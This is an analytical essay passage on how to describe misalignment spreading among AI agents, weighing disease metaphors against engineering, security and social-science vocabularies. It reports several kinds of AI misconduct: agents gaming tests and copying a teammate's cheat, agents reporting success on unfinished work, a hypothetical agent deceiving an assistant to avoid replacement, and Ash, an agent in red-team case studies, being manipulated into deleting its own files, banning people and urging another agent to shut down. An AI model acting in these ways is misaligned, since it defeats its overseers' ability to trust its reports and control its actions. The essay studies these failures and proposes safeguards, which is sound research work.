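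The frameworks in this section have done little better on the same tests.

| Framework | Agreement between examiners | Course | Response to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychopathia Machinalis* | A pilot with 12 raters | Expected course listed for each disorder, without measurements | Therapies proposed but untested |
| *Model Medicine* and *M-CARE* | No independently replicated case | Some agents observed over time | Treatment framework "entirely theoretical" |
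| *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* | Not applicable, as software measured the symptoms | Symptoms lasted 25 rounds after the push ended | Corrective instructions worked only partly |

Jeong's two hallucinating models would make a good treatment test. A researcher could diagnose a large group of such models, then randomly assign each to receive either corrected training data or rewritten instructions. Whatever it was called, the diagnosis would be useful if it predicted which remedy worked.

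### Why name disorders at all?

The best argument for these frameworks is that engineers need shared names for recurring patterns, whether or not machines can be ill. Jeong recalls that when OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered its users, people called the problem sycophancy, reward hacking, over-optimisation or an alignment failure. Without an agreed description, nobody could easily compare the case with milder ones in other models.

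They also argue that people often have to deal with a behaviour before they understand its mechanism. Doctors first recognised AIDS from a cluster of reports of unusual infections in previously healthy young men, before anyone had found the virus. Watson and Hessami say they chose psychopathology over engineering methods such as fault trees because it specialises in persistent patterns of behaviour that arise from a complex system.

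The AIDS example is strong, but it supports writing careful case reports more than using psychiatric names. "Sycophancy" already clearly describes a chatbot's flattery, and "Parasitic Hyperempathy" adds an untested claim about empathy.

Watson and Hessami sort AI disorders by behaviour, so an engineer can use their labels without knowing the cause. Jeong sorts them by cause, which is more useful for choosing a remedy but requires the engineer to find the cause first.

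## Do disease metaphors change what people decide?

Describing a problem as a virus can change what people want to do about it, but the effect is small and researchers haven't always reproduced it. The best-known experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was "a virus infecting" it, followed by the same crime figures. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group's answers favoured enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, compared with 56% of the virus group's. The other answers favoured reforms, such as reducing poverty.

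In four further experiments, they varied where the word appeared and what they asked.

| Where readers met "beast" or "virus" | Question | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence, with a matching verb later | What should the city do? | 74% | 56% |
| Opening sentence only | What should the city do? | 71% | 54% |
| A vocabulary exercise before the report | What should the city do? | 64% | 65% |
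| Opening sentence only | Which issue would you investigate? | 40% | 22% |
| Closing sentence only | Which issue would you investigate? | 31% | 36% |

The metaphorical word made a significant difference only when it came at the start of the report itself. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that people use the metaphor to interpret what they read next. Most versions of the report, for example, later describe a city whose "defense systems have weakened", which could suggest a poor immune system or a broken fence. Hardly anyone noticed the metaphor's influence. In the first experiment, only 3% of participants named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most named the crime figures.

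### One disputed answer

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found the effect again when people chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) then reported four experiments using a list of five policies. One experiment was in the Netherlands and three were in the United States. They added a neutral version of the report, which called crime "a problem".

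The word made no difference in any of the four experiments, including the last, which had 1,026 participants. Participants in that experiment scored 0 if their top two policies were both reforms and 2 if both were enforcement. The averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments that also measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word they saw.

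Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that the disagreement came from how one policy on the list, neighbourhood watch and community outreach, was classified. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as the original studies did. But on a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, people's average rating of this policy had fallen from 59 in the earlier study to 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform and combined part of the other team's data with their own new data, 34% of people who read the "beast" version chose enforcement, compared with 30% of those who read the "virus" version. Under the old classification, the same data seemed to show that "virus" made people favour enforcement more. The new classification is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the direction of the result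 depends on how one answer is classified.

A new experiment in the same paper avoided the problem by offering its 521 participants only two policies, more street patrols or better education. Patrols were chosen by 61% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53% of those who read the virus metaphor. That 8-point gap was much smaller than the 22-point gap between Republicans and Democrats. In 2011 the two researchers had reported that the metaphor mattered more than party.

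Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found a difference in the expected direction among 115 students and graduates when they excluded the quarter of participants whose answers mixed both approaches equally. The difference was no longer significant when they counted those answers as the original study had.

### How much can a word do?

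An effect of this size would be typical of choices about wording. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story or give statistics. The typical correlation between the choice and its persuasive effect was about 0.10, roughly the difference between persuading 55% and 45% of an audience. The correlation in the two-policy crime experiment was 0.09. O'Keefe and Hoeken also found that the option that worked better on average didn't reliably work better the next time.

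Two studies involving medical topics show no sign of a larger effect. *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding* reports that a medical analogy for climate change had small effects on people's beliefs, and the margins of error all included zero. *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination* reports that metaphorical wording did not affect whether people agreed with arguments about vaccination.

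These experiments concern crime, climate change and vaccination, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. The effect may be larger for AI. Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when people need it to understand the subject, and AI agents are less familiar than crime. People who work on AI also read about infected agents for years, while participants in the experiments read a single paragraph. If a metaphor affects which facts people look up, as it did in the fourth crime experiment, its influence could build up over time. But specialists may be less affected, because they know enough about AI systems to notice where the metaphor fails.

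Researchers could test the effect of disease metaphors directly by giving people accounts of the attack on Hugging Face that differ only in whether agents "infected", "copied" or "instructed" one another, then asking what OpenAI should do and who was responsible. If the effect were as small as in the two-policy crime experiment, comparing just two of these words would take nearly 1,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

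### Who gets the blame?

Disease metaphors can make an AI failure sound like bad luck, because nobody designs influenza. It is true that misalignment "spread through a population of agents", but that description leaves out decisions that somebody could have made differently. OpenAI gave many of its agents tasks that no model had ever solved, and it connected them to a package store where they could leave messages. Dijkstra disliked the word "bug" for much the same reason, since it obscures the programmer's responsibility for the error.

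Describing an AI system as an agent can also hide the developer's role. Freire and colleagues point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as an agent, which may encourage readers to attribute intentions to it. Calling a model "infected" makes it sound like a patient, and calling it "scheming" makes it sound like a culprit, but both descriptions leave out the people who built it. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and the conditions of its use. This term is useful because it covers both the system's actions and the company's choices.

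Public health involves many duties, even though nobody designs diseases. In many countries, doctors must report certain infections, and health authorities investigate and contain outbreaks. A restaurant that leaves chicken in the sun is responsible for its customers' food poisoning. People seem to apply this knowledge when they interpret the metaphor. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked how a city should deal with a literal virus, everyone suggested looking for its source and preventing its spread.

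Thinking about contagion can even help people notice a duty they would overlook with another metaphor in mind. The two researchers recount a case described by the criminal justice scholar George Kelling, in which a serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months. The police had information that could have prevented some of the attacks, but they kept it secret to trap him. Kelling blamed this on the police seeing themselves as hunters. Police who saw their job as protecting a community from further harm might have warned people.

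For AI, the corresponding duties would be to record what agents read and write, report incidents to outsiders and be able to stop agents quickly. The comparison is less helpful for deciding who should have these duties. A health authority usually didn't create the virus it investigates, whereas an AI developer trained the model, often chose its tasks and may hold the only complete records. The developer is therefore more like a restaurant under inspection than the health inspector, which is a good argument for giving independent investigators access.

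### Quarantine, vaccination, hygiene and therapy

Quarantine suggests cutting off an affected agent by closing its session, withdrawing its passwords and blocking its messages. This is easier to justify for agents than for people. Closing a session usually does little harm, so an operator can do it on weak suspicion. Quarantine helps if the agent is passing something on. But if 300 of 1,000 agents delete tests because of a shared instruction, their replacements will do the same until somebody rewrites the instruction. Quarantining agents also fails when the harmful text remains in a shared document. Blocking every message also stops honest agents' warnings, which greatly reduced cheating in some experiments.

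The closest thing to vaccination for AI agents is a warning in their standing instructions, which worked well against texts containing requests to copy them. Adding the warning to every agent takes almost no effort, so there is no reason to rely on herd immunity, as human vaccination programmes often do. In the simplest model, if R0 is 4, an outbreak can't grow once 75% of people are immune, because each case then infects only one other person on average. Stopping at 75% of agents would be a mistake because, even if the outbreak died out, the unprotected 25% could include the one agent with permission to delete a company's database. The warning is the wrong measure against a harmful note that contains no request to copy it, and inoculation prompting, despite its name, wouldn't help there either.

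The word "hygiene" suggests routine precautions, such as giving agents only the permissions they need, checking where a text came from before storing it and clearing out old memory files. It is misleading when it makes customers responsible for the manufacturer's job, as advice about "safe hex" did. Users can avoid pasting strangers' prompts into a chatbot, but they can't inspect its weights or fix the faulty test it learned to cheat on.

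The word "therapy" suggests working on the model itself, either by talking to it or by retraining it. The effect of talking ends with the conversation, and retraining is the wrong fix if the fault is in the instructions. The word also leaves out one of a developer's best options, which is to withdraw a faulty version of the model and bring back an earlier one, something no doctor can do with a patient.

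### Misalignment that starts after the tests

AI companies commonly test a model's alignment before they put it to use, then rely on the results in their risk reports. In May 2026, Redwood Research argued that these reports should also cover misalignment that starts and spreads during use. The argument has four steps:

1. A model behaves well in tests, but a rare situation in real work, such as an unusually ambitious task, leads one session to adopt a harmful long-term goal.
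2. That session has a reason to recruit others, because more agents working towards the goal make success more likely.
3. It influences them through shared code or the public internet, or by altering the files and servers that control them.
4. Many sessions then pursue a goal that the tests never detected.

A model that was misaligned from the start would have to hide this during most of its training and testing. In Redwood's scenario, the model has nothing to hide at that stage, so less capable models could pose the risk. Redwood considers the scenario the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future, but thought it "quite unlikely" with the models of the time, which were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning.

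Of the companies' reports that Redwood reviewed, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly discussed this kind of spread, and it left spread out of its overall risk assessment. The reports for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark didn't discuss it explicitly. Redwood proposed that Anthropic treat spread as a separate route to harm and discuss whether a model's motives remain stable during use, instead of assuming that they do.

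A company might reply that people used its earlier models without any such spread. Redwood answers that newer models are more capable, and that a misaligned session might wait for a good opportunity before trying to spread its goal. Both points are fair, but the second makes the theory hard to disprove by watching models in use.

The July attack on Hugging Face supports part of the argument, because agents influenced one another through a channel that OpenAI hadn't intended. But those agents were mainly trying to pass their own tests, so the attack is weak evidence that a long-term goal would drive agents to recruit others.

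Redwood's argument doesn't depend on a disease metaphor. It refers to "spread" but not to infection or immunity, and each step would still make sense if "copying" replaced "spread". Treating the problem as an epidemic could lead a company to underestimate it. An agent that rewrites the instructions used by every session affects them all through a common cause, not by spreading from one session to the next, so a low reproduction number would not be reassuring.

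Part of the argument can be tested before a model is released. The RogueHandoff-20 scenarios already measure whether a model continues half-finished misconduct that it finds in its own history. A September 2026 proposal would extend such tests to memory files, shared code, web pages, messages from other agents, and the summaries a model writes when its context fills up. Testers would search for the texts most likely to draw a model into misconduct, then record whether it continued the misconduct, ignored it or corrected it.

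A model might recognise that the testers had written its history, or continue the misconduct only because it was playing a role. To test whether the model passes the misconduct on as well as adopts it, researchers could give its output to a fresh model and compare the result with a chain that started from harmless text.

A model can do harm without adopting a harmful goal. Suppose an agent trying to avoid being replaced uses plausible engineering advice to persuade a trusted assistant to change a setting so that the agent keeps running. Calling the assistant "contaminated" would suggest cleaning or retraining it, although it was only deceived. Requiring a person to approve such changes would help whether the assistant was deceived or had adopted the agent's goal.

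## What other vocabularies describe faults and their spread?

Dependability engineering, systems safety, computer security and social science each have terms for how a failure starts and how it reaches others. People can use any of them to describe AI agents without mentioning disease. The fields look for faults in different places, so they lead to different repairs.

### Fault, error and failure

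Dependability engineers try to build systems that people have good reason to trust. Their standard definitions of failure, error and fault come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

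Suppose a shop's till program adds sales tax to children's shoes, which are exempt. The faulty line of code is dormant until somebody buys children's shoes. The purchase activates the fault, and the program calculates a total that is too high, which is an error. The till has failed if it charges that total, but if a shop assistant corrects the total first, there was an error but no failure.

The till also sends its totals to an accounting program. For that program, the till's failure is an external fault that causes new errors in the accounts. Laprie names the steps in this chain in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*. Activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns the error into a failure, and causation makes one system's failure a fault in the next.

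Unlike contagion, this chain doesn't require anything to reproduce. The accounting program ends up with a wrong tax figure, not a copy of the till's faulty line. Engineers trace the chain by checking which systems depend on which. Avizienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and add that the acceptance may be unthinking. By this definition, an accounting program that can't cope with wrong totals trusts the till, whether or not anybody decided that it should.

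A common protection against faults is to run several copies of a component and compare their results. This works for broken hardware, because parts usually break independently, but not for a reproducible design mistake, because every copy contains it. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when the copies fail in the same way, and they guard against it by having separate teams design each version.

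### Cascading failures among live agents

In a cascading failure, one part's failure causes other parts to fail, which can cause further failures. The usual example is a power grid. When a line fails, its load moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload and fail too. These lines fail because they are carrying more current, not because they caught something from the first line.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included cascading failures among its ten main risks for AI agents in December 2025. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* summarises a cascading failure as a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system. The security company Adversa AI quotes OWASP saying that the entry covers the "propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". A cascade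 can therefore start with an attack, a bug or a mistake.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what this can look like, but calls it "multi-agent amplification". For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, memory files and access to the chat platform Discord, and could run commands on their own machines. The eleven main case studies show that certain failures are possible, but not how often they happen.

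In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for a Discord server. Ash saved in its memory a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash emailed an agent called Flux to try to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the constitution listed them as banned, and sent the constitution's link to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to.

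In dependability terms, the link to an editable document was a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm. The holiday rule was the external fault, and Ash's email was a failure. Flux received an argument for shutting down, not a copy of the rule that Ash had followed. The link to the constitution is closer to contagion, because Jarvis could have followed the same rules and shared them again. But the case study shows only that Jarvis was exposed to the constitution, not that Jarvis adopted it.

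A cascade can also be circular. A researcher got the agents Ash and Flux to relay each other's messages, and they continued for more than a week, consuming computing resources, until an owner intervened. They also started designing a protocol for coordinating with each other. Each agent's output was the other's input, so the exchange could continue without either agent failing.

Another case shows a common-mode weakness. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that a thief had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email, and one praised the "good redundancy" of their separate judgements. But both had relied on confirmation from the Discord account itself, which a thief controlling the account would also have given. If the email had been true, both agents would have been wrong for the same reason.

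### Accidents without a broken part

Systems safety researchers study accidents that nobody can trace to one broken component. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems make such accidents almost inevitable. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways operators don't expect, and tightly coupled, so one event follows another before anyone can intervene. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can increase the danger because they add complexity.

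The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a method for analysing accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Controllers, which can be people or machines, are supposed to keep a system within constraints, such as never letting a train move with its doors open. To do this, they need the power to act, feedback about what is happening and an accurate picture of the system's state. STAMP analysts look for the constraint that nobody enforced and try to find out why.

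One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. As its legs unfolded, they probably produced a brief signal that the software treated as a landing, so it switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. Replacing the sensor with an identical one, or checking the program against its requirements, wouldn't have prevented the crash.

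The relay between Ash and Flux also lacked a constraint, since nothing required it to end. Feedback was missing too. Shapira and colleagues found that agents turned small requests into background processes that would run indefinitely, then reported success, so an owner who relied on those reports would have thought the work was finished. On this analysis, limiting running time and keeping an independent list of active processes would help more than looking for something wrong with either agent.

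### Untrusted input and too much privilege

Security specialists assume that somebody may be trying to cause harm. They call data untrusted if the system has no good reason to believe its source. Provenance is the history of a piece of data, including who wrote it and who could have changed it. Privilege is what a user or program has permission to do. A component is compromised once an attacker can control it.

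In this vocabulary, an attack spreads when a compromised component has the privileges to reach another, or when another component trusts its output. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes, among other routes, how attackers can poison an agent's memory, which changes its behaviour long after the original conversation. They can also forge messages between agents to misdirect a whole group. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* adds that agents may reuse or leak inherited credentials, which would give an attacker access to systems the agent didn't need.

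These descriptions still use some medical language. "Poisoning" is a metaphor, and SC Media reports that OWASP lists observable symptoms of cascading failures, such as rapid spread and spread between customers' systems. But the fixes are ordinary security measures, such as authenticating messages and restricting permissions. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* defines as giving agents only as much autonomy as a task requires.

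A researcher's impersonation of Ash's owner shows why provenance matters. The researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In a channel where the two had already talked, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different from the owner's and refused to cooperate. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name as proof of identity. The researcher then got Ash to delete its memory and configuration files and give the researcher administrative access.

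In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to tell Ash that a fictional person was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. One compromised agent had reached many people in a single step, without anyone else passing the message on.

The usual advice to separate instructions from data is hard to apply to language models. Shapira and colleagues point out that both reach the model as text in its context, so it can't reliably tell a command from a document that contains one. This makes it more important to limit an agent's privileges so that it can't, for example, delete files, however convincing the request is.

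### Norms, conformity and sensible mistakes

Social scientists have several terms for how people influence each other's behaviour. Imitation means copying an act one has observed. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, while an injunctive norm is what they approve of. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues used this distinction in research on littering. For example, litter on a street shows that people commonly drop it there, while a disapproving look shows that someone objects to littering.

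Conformity means going along with a group, sometimes against one's own judgement. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines was the same length as another. The answer was obvious, but when everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, participants agreed with them about a third of the time.

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades in 1992. In a cascade, people can sensibly ignore their own evidence because other people's earlier choices seem to outweigh it. A whole group can then make the same mistake, even without pressure to fit in.

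Suppose AI agents decide one after another whether to install a software package. The package is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each agent runs its own check, which is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier agents decided but not the results of their checks. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent follows its own check. The package is in fact unsafe.

1. The first agent's check wrongly indicates that the package is safe, so it installs it.
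2. The second agent's check makes the same mistake, so it also installs the package.
3. The third agent's check correctly indicates that the package is unsafe. But the agent can infer that the two earlier checks came out "safe". The odds that the package is safe are (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3, or a 70% chance. It installs the package.
4. The fourth agent can work out that the third would have installed the package whatever its check showed. The third agent's choice therefore adds no evidence, and the fourth is in the same position as the third was. So is every later agent.

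The chance that the first two checks are both wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and the chance that both are right is 49%. Otherwise the two checks cancel out, and the next two agents start again. In the long run, about 16% of groups (9/(9 + 49)) settle on the wrong answer. If 101 agents shared their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000.

Every agent reasoned correctly from what it could see, but the record contained only decisions, without the evidence behind them. Publishing the results of the checks would fix this. A cascade is also fragile. Even after a hundred installations, the record reflects only two checks, which make the odds about 5.4 to 1 that the package is safe. One public audit that is right 90% of the time would outweigh them if it found the package unsafe.

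Sharing reasons can also spread caution. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two discussed the requests, Doug explained that the request looked like part of a pattern of manipulation, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests from that researcher.

### One cheat in five vocabularies

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents copied a teammate's forbidden way of passing a faulty test after seeing it marked "accepted" in their team's record. Each vocabulary implies a different explanation for the copying.

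| Vocabulary | Where the fault lies | Prediction | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | In the first cheater and its susceptible teammates | Cheating follows contact with a cheat and spreads in chains | Isolate cheaters and warn the others |
| Dependability engineering | In the faulty test | Agents given a correct test will pass honestly | Correct the test, and check code with other tests |
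| Systems safety | In the missing link between agents that notice a bad test and someone who can correct it | Removing the cheater changes little, and the next bad test will cause new cheating | Act on agents' reports, and let them stop or reverse an acceptance |
| Security | In a record that agents believe without checking | Anyone who can write to the record can influence the team | Verify entries and keep unapproved code out |
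| Social science | In what the team appears to do and approve of | Approval increases copying and disapproval reduces it | Withdraw the approval publicly |

The disease description accurately describes the effect of contact, but it can't explain why the agents that had learned only how code gets accepted cheated alone. The engineering and systems safety descriptions can explain this because they include the faulty test and the acceptance rule as causes, and both existed before any agent cheated.

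The security prediction also holds. In many of the experiments, Vaid wrote the record in advance, using code from a cheater in an earlier experiment, and agents used it as if it were a real teammate's work. But in one comparison, agents were more likely to copy a cheat written by another agent (48 of 84) than one written by the experimenters (11 of 84). None of the five vocabularies clearly predicts that difference.

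The evidence for norms is mixed. Reversing an acceptance reduced copying, as the social description predicts. But when the cheater posted a message endorsing its own method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. The agents seem to have responded to the system's approval rather than a peer's. Lone agents cheated in 4 of 60 cases without an example, and in 12 of 60 when they saw a working cheat with no name attached. Attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. In that experiment, learning a method seems to have mattered more than learning what the team did.

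"Imitation" fits if it means taking an idea from someone else. Every agent that cheated in that experiment wrote its own code, so a method of cheating spread between agents rather than a piece of text.

The systems safety description has some outside support. Vaid cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. In Vaid's own experiments, reporting the faulty test didn't get it corrected.

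Vaid's main proposal is to label code as accepted only after it passes tests hidden from the agents. This would make sense under several of the vocabularies. A correct hidden test would catch code written to pass the faulty visible test, so the record would contain fewer cheats and the system would no longer appear to approve of them. The visible test would still be faulty, and honest agents would still need a way to report it. Vaid also suggests sending warnings to the team before the system accepts any work.

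### What the alternatives hide

Calling something a fault presumes a specification, or at least agreement about what the system is for. Avizienis and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a problem, since they allow for faults in the specification itself and accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Faults are harder to identify in a trained model than in the test in Vaid's experiments, where everyone agrees that 2 + 3 isn't 6, because nobody wrote down what the model should do in most situations.

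In another of Shapira's cases, a stranger asked Ash to keep a secret, and Ash disabled its own email to protect the secret. The owner lost a working email account, and the secret was still recoverable. Nearly everyone would call this a failure, but the fault could be the request, the agent's choice, the owner's settings, OpenClaw's broad permissions or the model's training. Shapira and colleagues leave open who was to blame. The word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault is useful here because somebody has to decide which of these was the fault.

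Systems safety can obscure differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated under the same conditions, so the missing controls can't be the whole explanation. A missing constraint is also easy to name after an accident, so a STAMP analysis is more convincing if it identifies the constraint beforehand and predicts what will go wrong without it.

Security terms can make every harmful message look like an attack. A careless request from their owners could have put Ash and Flux in a similar loop. The cheating agents used only the access they had been given, so they weren't intruders either. Security measures can also block useful exchanges. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two adapted Doug's method when it failed on Mira's machine. An unsafe practice could spread by the same route, but closing that route would also prevent this kind of help.

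The words "norm", "imitation" and "conformity" suggest that agents have minds. In people, a norm involves expectations about one another, and conformity often involves a wish to avoid standing out. Vaid's experiments measured what agents did when a label changed, which doesn't show that they wanted a team's approval. Language models readily continue patterns in their context, including an accepted cheat. Shapira and colleagues address this problem by stating that words such as "believed" refer only to observable behaviour. The rule is sensible, but readers may forget it by the time they read that an agent "believed" it had deleted a secret.

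"Information cascade" assumes less about motives, but it does assume that agents weigh evidence properly. In the software package example, a sensible agent would be no more confident after a hundred installations than after two. A researcher could show agents records of both lengths and compare how often they install the package. If many more install it after seeing the longer record, they are giving weight to choices that carry no new evidence, and "conformity" or plain pattern-following would be a better description.
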